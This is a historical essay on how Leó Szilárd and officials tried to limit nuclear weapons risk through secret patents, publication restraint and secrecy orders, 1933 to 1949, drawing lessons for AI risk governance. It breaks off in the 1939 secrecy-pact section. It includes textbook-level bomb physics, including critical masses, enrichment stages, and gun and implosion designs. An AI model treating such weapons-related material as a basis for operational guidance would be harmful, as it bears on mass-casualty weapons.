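# What Early Efforts Against Nuclear Weapons Risk Teach Those Working on AI Risk

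## The nuclear danger as scientists saw it, 1933 to 1945

An atomic bomb gets its energy from splitting the nuclei of heavy atoms. The United States built the first ones during the Second World War and dropped two of them on Japan in August 1945. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. A few physicists had begun to worry about such a weapon long before anyone knew how to make it. Between 1933 and 1949, they and a small number of officials tried to reduce the danger. They took out a secret patent, withheld papers, warned governments, imposed military secrecy, denied materials to Germany, calculated whether a bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, and finally proposed putting atomic energy under an international body. Researchers who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) have since studied these efforts to learn which of them helped.

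### The physics of a bomb

The nucleus of an atom consists of positively charged protons and uncharged neutrons. James Chadwick discovered the neutron in 1932. Because a neutron has no charge, a nucleus does not repel it, so it can get inside. When a neutron enters the nucleus of a heavy element such as uranium, the nucleus may break into two lighter pieces, a process called fission. Fission releases energy and more neutrons, about 2.5 on average according to *Scientists with a secret*, a 1976 article by the historian Spencer Weart on the physicists of 1939.

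Those neutrons make a chain reaction possible, in which the neutrons from one fission cause further fissions. The outcome depends on $k$, the average number of the 2.5 neutrons that go on to split another nucleus. One initial fission leads to $k^n$ fissions in the $n$th generation. The reaction dies out if $k$ is below 1, runs steadily if $k$ is exactly 1, as in a power station, and grows exponentially if $k$ is above 1. With $k = 2$, about eighty generations are enough to split every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium.

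Some neutrons escape through the surface of the lump, and nuclei absorb others without splitting. A bigger lump loses a smaller share through its surface, because volume grows faster than surface area. The critical mass is the mass at which $k$ just reaches 1. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021) gives 46 kg for a bare sphere of the pure explosive isotope of uranium. A surrounding jacket called a tamper lowers the critical mass by reflecting escaping neutrons back into the lump.

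That explosive isotope is uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. Isotopes are forms of one element whose nuclei differ only in their number of neutrons. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which absorbs neutrons and rarely splits, so a lump of natural uranium will not explode. The two isotopes are chemically identical, so engineers have to separate them by their tiny difference in mass, in many repeated stages. The early stages take the most work. *An elementary method to determine the critical mass of a sphere* (2025), a teaching paper from a Yale course on the Manhattan Project, puts 20% uranium-235 at roughly half the separation stages needed to reach weapons grade (about 90%), and beyond 20% the plant has only about one twenty-fifth as much material to process.

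Plutonium offers a way around this. When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, it turns into neptunium and then into plutonium-239, which also fissions. Chemists can separate plutonium from uranium because it is a different element. Making it in quantity takes a nuclear reactor, which runs a controlled chain reaction. Slow neutrons are more likely than fast ones to cause fission, so a reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material such as graphite or heavy water that slows neutrons down. A bomb cannot use slow neutrons, because the heat would push the uranium apart before much of it had reacted. Toby Ord recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that the American programme overlooked this problem for two years until the British pointed it out.

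Uranium-235 and plutonium needed different bomb designs. A uranium bomb could work by firing one piece of uranium-235 into another down a gun barrel. Plutonium would have started to react too early in a gun, so the designers at Los Alamos had to crush a ball of it inwards with shaped explosives, a technique known as implosion. *The atomic bomb* (2026), a recent history, traces all modern nuclear weapons back to the implosion design.

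### From an idea to a weapon

Worry about the nuclear danger began in 1933, five years before the discovery of fission in December 1938, where official chronologies such as the US Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events* tend to begin. In September 1933 newspapers reported a lecture in which Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed power from the atom as "moonshine". By his own later account, Leó Szilárd, a refugee in London, read the report, took offence, and thought of the neutron chain reaction while crossing a street. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay that compares the bomb with AI, dates the idea to 12 September, but Ord notes that historians dispute both the day and how much of the idea Szilárd had at first.

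| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1933 | Szilárd conceives the neutron chain reaction and keeps it to himself |
| 1934 | Szilárd applies for a patent; Enrico Fermi's group in Italy splits uranium without realising it |
| December 1938 | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discover fission in Berlin; Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explain it within weeks |
| March 1939 | Groups in Paris and New York find that fission releases neutrons |
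| 29 April 1939 | German officials hold a secret meeting on fission, and the war office starts a project |
| 2 August 1939 | Albert Einstein signs a letter of warning to President Roosevelt |
| October 1939 | The US government sets up the Uranium Committee, an advisory body under Lyman Briggs |
| Early 1940 | Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, in Britain, calculate that a uranium-235 bomb could be small |
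| Early 1941 | Glenn Seaborg's team isolates plutonium in the United States |
| July 1941 | The British MAUD report concludes that a uranium bomb is practicable |
| September 1942 | General Leslie Groves takes charge of the US programme, now with high wartime priority |
| December 1942 | The first reactor sustains a chain reaction in Chicago |
| 16 July 1945 | The United States tests a plutonium bomb in New Mexico |
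| 6 and 9 August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first bomb |

Even after the discovery of fission, good physicists disagreed about how worried to be. Weart repeats a story that Fermi, newly arrived in New York, worked out the size of the hole a kilogram of uranium would blow in Manhattan, then decided it would never happen. Niels Bohr thought a bomb would require turning the United States into "one huge factory". They had reason for doubt, because the bombs people imagined in 1939 were masses of natural uranium weighing tons. In May of that year, Francis Perrin, in Paris, published a paper that estimated the critical mass at 44 tons, or 13 tons with a reflector.

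Frisch and Peierls considered nearly pure uranium-235 and fast neutrons, and estimated a critical mass of about 0.6 kg. The true figure was more than seventy times larger. Scientists in Britain and the US soon suspected that the estimate was too low, and in November 1941 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences would say only that the critical mass was between 2 and 100 kg. But anything in that range would fit in an aeroplane. Frisch and Peierls were therefore right to conclude that a bomb was feasible, despite the error in the estimate that helped start the British programme.

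All five of the great powers in the war made some attempt:

- **Germany** began early, in 1939, and had the idea of a plutonium bomb by July 1940. It cut the priority of the work in 1942 and never got a reactor to run.
- **Britain** did the best early theory but lacked the spare industry for a bomb, and in 1943 it sent its scientists to join the Americans.
- **The Soviet Union** had an official programme from 1939, pushed it aside after the German invasion of 1941, and restarted it in 1943 with about 20 scientists.
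- **Japan** had around 100 researchers on the problem soon after 1941 and was short of uranium.
- **The United States** spent three years on small studies and then three years on an industrial project of enormous size.

Ord puts the cost of the American programme, up to August 1945, at $1.83 billion, or about $30 billion in 2016 money. That was only about nine days of American military spending during the war. At its peak in 1944 the programme took about 0.4% of US gross domestic product. (One passage of his report says a two-thousandth, which must be a slip, because the total came to 0.75% of a year's GDP and half of it was spent in 1944.) Some 60% of the money went to Oak Ridge, the site in Tennessee where the Army separated uranium isotopes, and 20% to the plutonium works at Hanford. Peak employment was a little over 125,000. Before September 1942 the government had spent only $15 million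 on the programme.

A handful of laboratories could develop the ideas for a bomb, but only a state could supply the factories needed to build one. A scientist who wanted to prevent or delay a bomb could therefore try to influence either what laboratories shared with each other or what governments decided, and Szilárd tried both.

### Leó Szilárd

Szilárd (1898–1964) grew up in Budapest, took his doctorate in Berlin and designed a refrigerator with Einstein, whose friendship helped him in 1939. He left Germany in 1933, when Hitler came to power, and spent much of his time in London finding posts for dismissed colleagues. In 1932 he had read *The World Set Free*, a novel by H. G. Wells in which atomic weapons wreck the world's cities and force the survivors to form a world government. He later wrote that he understood what a chain reaction would mean ("I knew because I had read H.G. Wells")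 and wanted secrecy for that reason.

By January 1939 Leo Szilard was in New York with, in Weart's words, "neither a job nor a home", and he was the only person who had spent five years thinking about nuclear energy and secrecy together. He campaigned to keep fission results out of print, drafted the letter that Einstein signed, and helped Fermi build the Chicago reactor. He later turned against using the bomb, and in July 1945 he and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to drop it on Japan without first offering clear terms of surrender. In 1962 he founded the Council for a Livable World, an arms-control group (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *The Living Legacy of Council Founder Leo Szilard*, 2015).

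### Why AI researchers took up the case

AI risk is the danger that highly capable AI systems will do harm on a very large scale, either because people misuse them or because the systems act in ways that their developers did not intend and cannot stop. Most of the concern is about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and its developer cannot withdraw it after release. In 2026, people work on AI risk at the companies that build frontier models (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), in government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, and in universities and non-profits. They often discuss the comparison with nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports on a meeting in Washington that February, held with the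 Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies. People from industry, government, universities and think tanks discussed what the AI field could learn from the nuclear age.

Interest in Szilárd arose from doubt about whether early work on AI risk could achieve anything. By 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, was asking how far old long-range predictions could guide it. In MIRI's *Can we know what to do about AI?* (2013), Vipul Naik warns that a model whose near-term forecasts came true may still be wrong about the far future. *Examples of early action on risks*, from the research project AI Impacts, describes a more specific worry among sceptics. They saw AI safety work as addressing a new kind of problem and relying on a complicated prediction, while most eminent scientists were unconcerned. The work began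 fifteen years or more before the expected problem, its solutions were of little use for anything else, and it got hardly any feedback. Very few successful efforts to reduce a risk share these features. AI Impacts wanted to know whether this was because people seldom make such efforts or because the efforts fail.

People had cited Leó Szilárd as someone who predicted a dangerous technology years in advance and successfully acted to reduce the risk, and MIRI had Katja Grace check whether this was true. Her 72-page study, *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), draws on primary and secondary sources and two interviews. She concluded that Szilárd did foresee the technology years ahead. He correctly predicted that a chain reaction was possible, that it could make a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, and that such bombs might matter in a war with Germany.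 Her findings on whether he acted usefully are much more mixed. MIRI's announcement of the study, *New report*, warns that nobody had separately vetted her conclusions, and where a specialist historian disagrees with her, the historian's view should usually be preferred. AI Impacts later used her report to compare Szilárd's patent with the sceptics' description and found it a reasonably good match, although the first bomb came about eleven years after the patent, not fifteen.

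Ord asks more broadly what people who expect other technologies to change the world can learn from the making of the bomb. He treats the war as something close to a natural experiment, since five countries attempted the same thing under different conditions. His main tool is a diagram of everything a bomb required, which shows alternative routes side by side and grades the difficulty of each step from "easy" (almost any major power could do it within a year) to "extreme". He relies heavily on Richard Rhodes's two popular histories for facts and on the official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission for costs. The report came out in November 2022, but the access dates in its references are from 2016, so much of it probably predates the current generation of AI. Ord lists differences that might weaken the parallel: there is no world war, AI is not primarily a weapon, and companies may matter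 more than states.

### How to judge an effort

Ord distinguishes between judging the scientists' decisions *ex ante*, by what they knew at the time, and *ex post*, by how things turned out.

Szilárd's 1933 idea seems to have been poorly supported as physics, but it may still have justified precautions. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, which Grace conducted in April 2014, Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, calls Szilárd "half-crank and half-visionary". Szilárd's 1934 patent depended on a nuclear reaction that nobody had ever observed, and the mechanisms he had in mind would not have worked. Wellerstein sees no good reason why anyone at the time should have believed him. The scheme looked brilliant only in hindsight, after fission was discovered. That verdict on the physics seems fair, but Szilárd himself claimed only a small but real possibility of such a bomb. Even a small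 chance of a weapon thousands of times stronger than any other can justify a precaution that takes little effort.

Neither test shows how much difference an effort made. That difference is its counterfactual effect, the gap between what happened and what would have happened without it. A wise decision can have no counterfactual effect if somebody else was about to do the same thing or if the outcome did not depend on it. Nobody can observe a world in which Szilárd stayed out of physics, so any estimate involves guesswork, but the guesses are better here than in most history because several groups were working independently on the same problems.

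Szilárd kept quiet about the chain reaction. As far as Ord can tell, only one other person thought of it between 1933 and the end of 1938, the Soviet physicist Lev Landau, who did little with it. Once the news of fission got out, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer in California all thought of the possibility within about a week of one another. One man could have kept the idea secret for years in 1934, but only for a few days by February 1939. Measurements could be kept secret for longer, since few laboratories could make them and some got them wrong.

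## Patents as a means of control

Besides keeping quiet about the chain reaction, Szilárd applied for a patent on it. This was odd for a man who wanted secrecy, because an inventor normally has to publish how an invention works to get a patent. In return, the state lets him stop other people from making, using or selling it for a number of years. The right holds only in the country that grants it, and the owner has to enforce it in court. Szilárd used a provision of British law that let him get the patent without publishing it. From 1942, the United States government also filed about 2,100 secret patent applications on its inventions for the bomb.

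### The patent of 1934

Szilárd's patent is GB630,726, "Improvements in or relating to the Transmutation of Chemical Elements". Its date causes confusion. Wellerstein, in *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb*, puts the filing in 1933 in one passage and in 1934 in another. The idea dates from 1933 and all the paperwork is later:

- In March 1934 Szilárd wrote an early application, including a claim that he afterwards removed.
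- On 28 June and 4 July 1934 he filed the two descriptions on which the patent rests.
- In April 1935 he filed the complete specification.
- In late March 1936 the Patent Office accepted it and, at his request, did not publish it.
- In late September 1949 the Patent Office published it, about a month after the first Soviet test.

Wellerstein goes through the text on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog. Szilárd claimed a method of releasing nuclear energy through a chain reaction whose links are particles with no positive charge and about the mass of a proton, or a multiple of that mass. The neutron fits this description. He probably kept the wording loose because Chadwick had discovered the neutron only two years before and similar particles might exist. Up to this point the claim is close to how a reactor works. The trouble starts with his main example, which needs two alternating reactions:

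$$^{12}\text{C} + {}^{2}n \rightarrow {}^{13}\text{C} + n$$

$$^{9}\text{Be} + n \rightarrow {}^{8}\text{Be} + {}^{2}n$$

Here $n$ is a neutron and ${}^{2}n$ is a dineutron, two neutrons stuck together. A carbon nucleus absorbs a dineutron and releases a neutron. A beryllium nucleus absorbs that neutron and releases a dineutron, which goes on to the next carbon nucleus. When the two lines are added, the free particles cancel, and the net effect is to move one neutron from beryllium to carbon. Removing a neutron from beryllium-9 takes 1.67 million electronvolts (MeV), and carbon-12 releases about 4.95 MeV when it gains one, so each round would yield about 3.3 MeV. This is about 330,000 times the energy a molecule of TNT releases, but much less than the 200 MeV or so from a fission.

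In theory the reaction would release energy, but it would not run. Two neutrons do not stay bound to each other, so the dineutron, whose discovery Wellerstein dates to 2012, is too unstable to carry a chain from one nucleus to the next. Even if it were stable, the chain could not grow, because each reaction uses up one particle and releases one. That makes $k$ at most 1, and any losses would lower it.

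Szilárd understood that a growing chain needs an element that gives out two neutrons for every one it absorbs. He suggested that beryllium might do this as well:

$$^{9}\text{Be} + n \rightarrow {}^{8}\text{Be} + n + n$$

This reaction consumes 1.67 MeV. The incoming neutron must supply that energy, and the two outgoing neutrons share what remains, so after a few generations none is fast enough to continue the chain. Szilárd had no evidence that any other element would do better, but he still designed the rest of the machine, with a neutron source, a heat exchanger and a turbine. His July addition mentioned uranium, but only as something that might emit X-rays when struck by fast electrons. By April 1935 he was further from the truth, writing that a chain needed two different "isotopes of the neutron" and introducing a particle made of four neutrons.

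Szilárd's best guess is in the claim that he removed. In March 1934 he had written that chain reactions of ordinary neutrons alone were possible only in a "metastable" element, meaning one heavy enough to release energy by breaking up. He gave uranium and thorium as examples. Wellerstein warns against reading fission into this. Szilárd picked the two elements because they emit alpha particles, which does not by itself make an element a good fuel, and he expected the nuclei to become radioactive rather than split.

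A blog reader addressed as Gene thought Wellerstein was too hard on Szilárd. The reader noted that Rutherford had proposed both the neutron and double neutrons in a 1920 talk, so the dineutron was respectable speculation. Wellerstein granted this but still found it strange to seek a monopoly on processes that depended on particles nobody had found.

Wellerstein and Grace also disagree, at least on the surface, about whether the patent describes a bomb. Wellerstein calls it "Definitely not a bomb, and not really a reactor." Grace's study, in a passage that AI Impacts quotes, finds the critical mass, the tamper and the potential for explosives in the filings of June and July 1934. Both can be right, because anyone who assumes an element that multiplies neutrons can work out that it has a critical mass and that a tamper will lower it, without knowing which element it is. Szilárd had worked out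 the geometry of a bomb five years early, but he did not yet have the nuclear reaction it needed.

### What Szilárd wanted from it

Section 30 of the Patents and Designs Act 1907 allowed an inventor to assign a weapons patent to the Crown and have it kept secret, but only if a government department agreed to take it. The War Office turned Szilárd down. A letter from the physicist Frederick Lindemann, head of Oxford's Clarendon Laboratory, helped persuade the Admiralty to accept the patent in February 1936. The patent is mostly about power production, but Szilárd told the Admiralty that the process could contribute to bombs "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs", and that foreign powers might use them. He may have had to stress bombs to qualify, since the section was for weapons.

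Historians disagree about Szilárd's purpose. Weart thinks he wanted to control how the discovery was used. Wellerstein told Grace that Szilárd was trying to interest the British authorities. Security officials and technical experts had to review a secret military patent, and Szilárd hoped that they would pay for research. Wellerstein does not believe that Szilárd expected a patent to stop the Germans, or that he feared them as much in 1934 as he did in 1939. Grace's own study leaves Szilárd's aim unclear.

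There is evidence both that Szilárd wanted patents to give him control over his work and that he wanted the armed services to act on the chain reaction. He belonged to a generation of physicists who had begun to patent their work so that any profits would go back into science. In March 1936 he set out a plan for control in a letter to Fermi. He wrote that he took out patents only to assign them to a third party if they proved useful, and asked whether Fermi might do the same with his own patent on slow neutrons. But at about the same time as his first patent, and under the same title, Szilárd had filed a second, GB440,023, on making radioactive elements with neutrons. This method worked, and he does not seem to have tried to keep it secret. He took only the chain reaction to the armed services, which suggests that he wanted them to act on it. Perhaps he wanted both a British programme and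 a say in how it was run.

The patent did little for either purpose, and it did not hide the idea. Szilárd was already hiding the idea by not talking about it, and a sealed file in London could not prevent a physicist in Berlin or Rome from thinking of it too. Because the file was sealed, that physicist would not even have learned from it that someone else owned the idea. The file also contained little worth protecting. Wellerstein calls fifteen years a very long time to keep secret something that "reveals nothing of any practical utility".

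Szilárd's secret patent also failed to raise alarm. He wanted both to warn people and to keep the idea secret, but a secret patent could alarm only the officials who read it. Those officials saw a scheme that depended on a reaction nobody had observed. The Admiralty took the patent but funded nothing. Wellerstein thinks the British showed some patience in making it secret at all.

It is hard to know whether money from the Admiralty would have changed much. Szilárd planned to fire neutrons at many elements and see whether any started a chain reaction. According to Wellerstein, he meant to begin with iridium, fifteen places before uranium in the periodic table, and was not an especially good experimenter. Even Fermi's excellent group had already bombarded uranium and missed fission. If the British had discovered fission in 1936, they would have had three more years to build a bomb before the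 war, and so would the Germans if the news had got out.

The patent was mainly useful to Szilárd himself. He had worked on the problem for five years, so as soon as he heard of fission he knew he had to find out how many neutrons each fission releases, and he set up an experiment to measure it. This put him only days ahead in physics, since others saw the possibility of a chain reaction almost at once, but it helped him more in politics because he alone had already thought about what to do next.

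A memorandum might have served him better. He could have left out the machine and told a few trusted physicists and officials to watch for any reaction in which one neutron releases more than one. They would not have had to believe in dineutrons, and they would have had something to do when the evidence arrived.

### The French applications

Joliot-Curie's team in Paris, the next to seek patents on the chain reaction, already knew about fission. On 1 and 2 May 1939, weeks after publishing their finding that fission releases neutrons, they applied for patents on a nuclear reactor. In the first application they described uranium with a moderator, preferably heavy water, surrounded by a reflector, with the heat turning water to steam. They said that thorium could replace the uranium, and they worried a good deal about the reaction running away. In the second they proposed ways to control it,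 including inserting rods that absorb neutrons, which is still standard, and stranger methods such as vibrating the whole device. A third application, which the French government granted in 1951, was explicitly for a bomb.

The reactor applications also went to the US Patent Office. This was a problem for Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) and with it the American work on fission. On 7 March 1942 he wrote to Conway Coe, the Commissioner of Patents, to ask for help in "a special field of some difficulty". The Nuclear Secrecy Blog explains that if Coe granted the patents, he would have to publish them, and anybody could then read how a reactor might work and that uranium might explode. Bush also could not judge the loyalties of the foreign owners. Joliot-Curie was in occupied Paris, and his colleague Hans von Halban had escaped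 to Britain and was using the patents to win France a place in atomic energy after the war. To contest the applications, Bush would have to argue about atomic energy in public.

Coe's solution was a law from the First World War that let the Commissioner keep a patent application secret if it bore on national security. Congress had passed it out of concern that inventions like the submarine would reach the enemy, and had revived it at the start of the new war. Officials said that a secret application went to "sleep", meaning that nobody examined it, granted it or argued about it until the secrecy ended. Coe put the French applications to sleep, and Bush began to think about a full-time patent censor for the bomb project.

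The dispute resumed after the war. In 1959 the US Court of Customs and Patent Appeals rejected the French applications because a skilled person could not have built a reactor from them. The government preferred a patent by Fermi and Szilárd, filed in December 1944, two years after their reactor ran. Wellerstein thinks this was a little unfair. Any proposal from 1939 will seem insubstantial compared with a reactor that has been built, and without the secrecy the Patent Office would quite likely have granted the French patents at the time.

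Those events show how much secrecy can reduce the value of a patent. The French lost twenty years in which they might have licensed or enforced their claims, and a court then judged those claims against later knowledge. They had no opportunity during the war to use the patents to gain influence in Washington, regardless of what the patents covered.

### The government's own patents

Bush next made sure that the government owned everything. The Manhattan District, the Army organisation that ran the bomb project, had a Patent Division, whose official history records a presidential directive to control the project through patents. Contractors signed a short clause that assigned their rights to the government, and the director of OSRD held all the patents. Between 1942 and January 1947 the division, under Captain Robert Lavender, registered more than 5,600 inventions and filed some 2,100 applications.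 They fell into 493 of the Patent Office's subject classes and ranged "from the raw ore as mined to the atomic bomb". More than 150 concerned the Calutron, a machine that Ernest Lawrence's laboratory in Berkeley had designed to separate uranium isotopes with magnets.

The patents were meant to secure control at home and among allies after the war, not to defend against an enemy. Picker (2014), a law professor in Chicago, remarks that nobody could have expected a country attacking the United States to respect its patents. He quotes Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, who said that scientific and industrial staff in each of the partner countries had to assign their inventions to their own government, and that the governments held the rights "in a fiduciary sense" until they could settle the matter later. WVIA (2008), a public radio station carrying a report on Wellerstein's research, mentions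 fears that someone abroad might patent a key process first, or that the project's own scientists might use their patents to control how others used their inventions.

Szilárd's conduct gave some basis for the second fear. By 1943 he had a strong claim to the reactor, and he tried to use it to gain more say in how the project was run. According to the radio report, he wanted money, and he may have wanted both. Groves told him to sign over his rights or leave. Szilárd decided that he could do nothing useful from outside, and signed. His rights were a poor bargaining tool because Groves controlled the one thing Szilárd wanted more, a place in the project.

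Groves could not treat everyone this way. Seaborg's team had done most of its basic work on plutonium before it had an OSRD contract, so the government did not automatically own the patents. The inventors wanted them, and so did the University of California, although only a couple of its regents had any idea what the patents were about. The dispute lasted until 1955, when the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over from the Army in 1947, gave each inventor $100,000. Fermi had a similar quarrel over his slow-neutron patent, which covered a basic process in the production of atomic energy. In *Slow Neutrons*, the historian Simone Turchetti follows the dispute over what royalties the government owed for using it during and after the war. The inventors in both cases had a claim to payment and waited years for it, but they did not stop the government from using their inventions.

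If the French had won in 1959, the result would probably have been much the same. The Commission could have declared their patents in the public interest, which would have left them with royalties but no power over who built reactors.

Congress had given the Commission that power in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act barred new patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or for atomic weapons, revoked any that already existed, and promised the owners compensation. For other uses of atomic energy, the Commission could open a patent to all and set the royalties. In 1954 Congress relaxed the rules to encourage civilian nuclear power, and many wartime patents came out of secrecy in the next two years. The bar on weapons patents stayed, but government lawyers avoided it by describing parts of the bomb as general-purpose devices. For example, the switch that fired the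 32 detonators of the Nagasaki bomb appears in a published patent as a switch that closes many circuits within a tiny fraction of a second.

Once the 1946 Act was in force, the government hardly needed its two thousand patent applications. It could forbid private ownership in the dangerous part of the field by statute, which bound every American inventor whether or not the government had filed first. Wellerstein similarly concludes in *Patenting the bomb* (2008) that patents now look inadequate, and perhaps unnecessary, for controlling such a weapon. But he also points out that no law on atomic energy existed in 1942. Patents were one of the few legal tools Bush and Groves had, and they could use them without telling Congress what the inventions were for.

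### Secrecy orders since 1951

During the Second World War the Patent Office issued more than 11,000 secrecy orders on inventions of all kinds, and at the end of the war it cancelled them in bulk. Congress restored the power to issue them in the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, during the Korean War. If a defence agency decides that publication would be "detrimental to the national security", the Patent Office must withhold the patent and forbid the inventor to disclose the invention. An inventor who breaks an order risks a fine of $10,000 and two years in prison. According to the Federal Register (2025), an order lasts a year, and an agency can renew it for as long as the national interest requires. The longest Manhattan Project case that Wellerstein has found is an application on the corrosion of nickel, filed in September 1945 and granted in July 2004.

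The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* reproduces the Patent Office's figures:

| Fiscal year | Orders in effect at year's end | New orders | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 |

The patent attorney Hansen (2026), in *Your patent sucks*, reports 6,543 secrecy orders in effect and 18 on private inventors for fiscal 2025, but gives no source. That total is higher than the 6,149 that the House Committee on Government Operations reported for the end of 1958 in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). New orders rose eightfold between 2020 and 2024. The Navy and the Air Force requested most of them.

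These totals exaggerate how far the state restrains private inventors. Most orders cover work that the government paid for, so the government is mostly silencing itself, as the Federation of American Scientists observed in 2016. Private inventors still have reason to complain about the process. The House committee found in 1980 that no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate. Inventors had made only 29 claims for compensation to the Defense Department since 1945, about one for every thousand orders. Inventors can hardly prove what an invention would have earned when they are not allowed to show it to customers.

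Secrecy also reduces invention. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross 2022) compared firms' patenting before and after the wartime secrecy orders. Firms that received orders moved their patenting away from the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960, long after the orders had ended. This might be the most interesting result in the literature on invention secrecy for someone who thinks a field is dangerous, because it suggests that orders can steer firms away from it. But patent counts cannot distinguish firms that stopped working in a field from firms that kept working in it but stopped filing patents.

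In Britain, too, the state can now impose secrecy on a patent application, under section 22 of the Patents Act 1977. Szilárd had to ask for secrecy and find a department that would agree to it. Mondaq's *The Patent You Can Never Publish* describes how software checks each application, within days of filing, against keywords and performance figures from the Ministry of Defence. If officials then issue a secrecy direction, withdrawing the application does not lift it.

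### Whom a patent can bind

A patent constrains those whom a court can reach and who have something to lose there. These include companies, universities and contractors under one legal system, even if they made the invention independently. A patent seriously constrains an industry that wants to sell reactors openly. It hardly constrains the government that granted it, which can use the invention and argue about payment later, as Fermi and Seaborg found. It does not constrain a hostile government at all. The Soviet Union built its reactors and its bomb without a licence, and no American court could have made it pay.

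Secrecy makes a patent even weaker as a means of control. The US Patent Office does not grant a patent while the application is under a secrecy order, so the owner has nothing to enforce until the order ends. The order restricts what the applicant can say, but it has no effect on a stranger who has the same idea and may not know that the application exists. A government that wants to stop other people from using a technique therefore has to publish the patent or pass a law, and neither would keep the technique secret.

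Szilárd's 1936 letter to Fermi contained the beginnings of a better scheme. Fermi held the slow-neutron patent, which covered a working process that every natural-uranium reactor would need. If the leading physicists had given patents like that to a common body before the war, that body could have set conditions for commercial reactors in the countries where it held rights, but it would have had no power over a wartime bomb programme.

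### AI

Patents do little to restrain AI today. Google has held an American patent on the transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all current language models, since 2019. Its competitors have still built their products on transformers, and Google is not known to have used the patent to stop any of them. An AI company that sued a rival could be countersued over the rival's own patents, and it would have trouble proving how the rival trained a model inside its own data centre.

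Publishing a patent can also make a dangerous technique easier to copy. *Every Patent Is a Spy Report* (Keller, 2026) argues that the audience for patents has changed and that filings are now the world's largest open-source intelligence database. An AI researcher who patented a dangerous method to keep others from using it would be giving them the instructions. The patent might deter firms that feared a lawsuit, but not criminals or foreign armies.

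In June 2026 Republicans in the US House of Representatives proposed using patent law against foreign rivals. Their bill would prevent entities on federal security watchlists from receiving or enforcing American patents (Esfandiari, 2026, *Prohibiting Adversarial Patents Act Would Limit Patent Rights of National Security-Designated Entities*). A listed AI company would lose some income and bargaining power in the United States. The bill would not slow the company's research, and the company might respond by publishing less in America.

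Trade secrets matter more than patents in practice. A trade secret is valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep confidential, and since 2016 American owners have been able to sue in federal court over its theft. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges, as they did in 2024 against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer accused of taking files about the company's AI supercomputers while he had dealings with Chinese firms. The law does not prohibit independent discovery, so it cannot stop a laboratory from working out the same method itself. But it gives companies a reason not to publish, and the developers of frontier models now keep much of their training methods secret.

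That secrecy probably slows the spread of some dangerous capabilities. But it is a by-product of competition, and a company can end it whenever openness is more profitable, for instance by releasing an open-weight model. It also keeps outsiders from getting information they would need to judge whether a model is safe.

Secrecy orders could in principle apply to AI, since the test in the 1951 Act is harm to national security and the Act makes no exception for software. Outsiders cannot tell how often they do, because the Patent Office counts orders by agency and type but not by subject. More importantly, the government can issue an order only if someone has applied for a patent. A company can instead keep its methods as trade secrets, and it has the most reason to do so for the most sensitive ones.

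Patents have restrained a risky technology under better conditions. The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, owns important patents on CRISPR gene editing. When it licensed them to the seed company Monsanto in 2016, it forbade their use for gene drives, which spread an altered gene through a wild population. Such a restriction is easier to enforce on agricultural companies because they are visible, sell in countries with working courts, and need the licence.

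Patents could help control AI only under similar conditions. The patented technique would need to be hard to replace and its use detectable from outside, which favors chips and the machines that make them over training methods. All serious developers would have to do business where the patent owner could sue. The owner would have to care enough about safety to refuse money, and would have to file before anyone else published the idea. Even then, the patent would work only against companies with products to sell. Thousands of people running an open-weight model on their own computers are too many to sue, and most have no revenue to lose.

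## The attempt to keep fission research out of print, 1939 and 1940

Szilárd first proposed a secrecy agreement among physicists in 1935, while his patent application was pending. He suggested in a letter to Lindemann that nuclear physicists should share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries. He predicted that most people would think this step premature until it was too late to take it. Weart recounts that the leading British physicists showed little enthusiasm. They doubted his physics, suspected from his patents that he wanted money, and found secrecy foreign to science. The discovery of fission gave Szilárd a real reaction to keep secret. He tried again in 1939, when a French team refused to join, and in 1940, when American physicists withheld their papers.

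### The pact of 1939

Fermi had been in New York for about three weeks when news of fission arrived. Szilárd suggested they keep their work on it secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilárd later recalled that both wanted to be conservative. To Fermi this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, and to Szilárd it meant assuming one would happen and taking precautions.

Szilárd turned to Paris because he misinterpreted a telegram. In late January a secretary at Columbia University mistakenly opened a telegram from Halban to a visiting colleague, which said that Joliot-Curie's experiments were secret. Szilárd assumed that the French were looking for neutrons from fission and keeping it secret. Joliot-Curie had not begun work on fission when the colleague left Paris, and it is unclear what the telegram was about, but the French did soon start looking for these neutrons.

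On 2 February 1939, Leo Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, warning that fission might allow a chain reaction, and perhaps bombs that would be extremely dangerous in the hands of certain governments. He said physicists might need to stop publishing on the subject. His colleagues in New York had not yet decided, and he would cable if they did. He was writing only to explain that possible cable, though he added that he would take Joliot-Curie's own views on secrecy seriously.

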